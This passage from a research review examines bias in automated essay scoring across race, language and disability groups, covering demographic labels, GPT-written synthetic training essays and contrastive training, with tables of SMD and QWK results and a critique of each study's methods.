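| Asian | 3.32 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| English learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Students with a disability | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |

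Ch'ng and Chua conclude that the labels made the model favour marginalised groups, but the effect for race was tiny. Black students' average error was 0.01 points higher than White students' without labels and 0.04 points higher with them. Adding labels raised the number of group comparisons with a significant difference in error from 4 to 7 out of 19, but the three new differences were by gender, economic status and English learner status. The same racial comparisons showed significant differences with and without labels.

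Compression could explain most of this without any favouritism, since less accurate scorers tend to compress scores more. Students with a disability had both the lowest human scores and the largest rise. The researchers could have tested whether the model used the labels by giving it the same essays with the labels changed.

### Synthetic essays for under-represented groups

Badola and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adding essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o to the training data. After inferring the race of the students behind the five examples, the model wrote new essays in a similar style, at a score level the team chose. The team added only essays based on examples from Asian, Black, Hispanic and other non-White students, and kept those with right and wrong guesses about race apart. It then trained a small scoring model on each set. The table shows the SMDs on 2,000 student essays:

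| Synthetic essays added | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other | Highest minus lowest | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.825 |
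| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.833 |

The synthetic essays moved every group's marks closer to the human ones, which Badola and colleagues describe as mitigating bias. But the original model had scored all groups too high by about the same amount, and the essays mostly corrected that shared error. White students' SMD fell too, by 0.06 to 0.15, although the team added no essays for them. The differences between groups didn't shrink. With GPT-4o they roughly doubled, though this could be chance because the test included only 98 Asian students. Wrong guesses worked about as well as right ones, so it seems unlikely that the essays helped by capturing how each group writes.

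Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, found a real narrowing of the gap for one group. They trained separate scorers for seven PERSUADE prompts and added synthetic essays at every score level, without targeting any race. They used the version of the SMD that a general shift in marks doesn't affect.

The original scorers scored Asian and Pacific Islander students too high, and the synthetic essays reduced this error on all seven prompts. On an essay about driverless cars, the gap fell from above 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.1. Each prompt had only 15 to 43 of these students in the test set, so the figure for any one prompt is rough, but a reduction on all seven is unlikely to be due to chance.

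The original scorer for essays about driverless cars may have rewarded words from the question. It gave a 3 to an essay that a human had marked 1, apparently in part because the essay kept using "driverless" and "car". "Driverless" also strongly influenced the scores of Asian and White students, the two groups the scorer overmarked. If the scorer was rewarding such words, it was reacting to features of the text and did not need to infer anyone's race.

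Average QWK over the seven prompts rose from 0.817 to 0.822 with GPT-4's essays, but fell to 0.789 with GPT-4o's. Most of that fall came from the prompt about a cowboy, where QWK dropped from 0.765 to 0.610. A developer would have to check each prompt before using the method.

### Contrastive training for second-language writers

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, changed the training method itself. Their scorer represents each essay as a point in a space with many dimensions. They trained it on about 34,000 sets of three essays:

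- an anchor essay, *A*
- a positive example, *P*, by a writer from the other language group with almost the same human score
- a negative example, *N*, with a clearly different score

If *d* is the distance between two points, the training minimises:

loss = max(0, *d*(*A*, *P*) − *d*(*A*, *N*) + 1)

Suppose *P* is 2.0 away from the anchor and *N* is 2.5 away. The loss is 2.0 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, and training moves the points until *N* is at least 1 further from the anchor than *P* is. Essays of equal quality by native and second-language writers should then end up close together. Half the sets start from a native writer's essay and half from a second-language writer's. Fan and Yun then trained the scorer to turn each point into a mark.

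They measured the gap among essays with human scores above 0.8 on a 0–1 scale, where the original model undermarked second-language writers relative to native ones. The table compares their method with two alternatives:

| Method | Gap at high scores | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Giving second-language essays more weight | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Penalising the model for encoding language group | 0.071 | 0.701 |
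| Contrastive training | 0.062 | 0.756 |

On a 1–6 scale, contrastive training would cut the gap from about 0.5 points to 0.3. It also lowered marks overall by about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, but a developer could correct this by adding a constant to every score.

The main weakness is how Fan and Yun matched essays. They combined ASAP 2.0, marked from 1 to 6, with ELLIPSE, marked from 1 to 5 and written only by English learners, and treated equal positions on the two scales as equal quality. A top mark in ELLIPSE may not mean the same as a top mark in ASAP 2.0. If it doesn't, part of the original gap was a real difference between essays, and the training taught the scorer to ignore it. Repeating the test on ASAP 2.0 alone would remove the problem.

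Fan and Yun's count of 731 test essays above 0.8 is also puzzling. If their scale runs from 0 for the lowest mark to 1 for the highest, only a 6 in ASAP 2.0 lies above 0.8. Ch'ng and Chua count 200 essays with a 6 in the whole corpus, so the test set, which holds a fifth of the data, should include about 40. The other 690 or so would have to come from ELLIPSE, which contributes only about 1,300 test essays, so either the scale works differently or the count is wrong.

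Fan and Yun didn't test race. A developer could pair essays by Black and White students who answered the same prompt and got the same mark, which would avoid the problem with the two scales. But human marks are noisy, so the paired essays would still differ slightly in quality. The benefit might also be small, because second-language writing has fairly consistent features that a model can be trained to discount, while the evidence from XLNet and GPT-4o suggests that race leaves much weaker traces.

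None of these studies tested a correction for age, and there seems to be no published one for essay scoring. Contrastive training could pair younger and older writers who answered the same question equally well, but FCE, which has the necessary age labels, has too few older writers.
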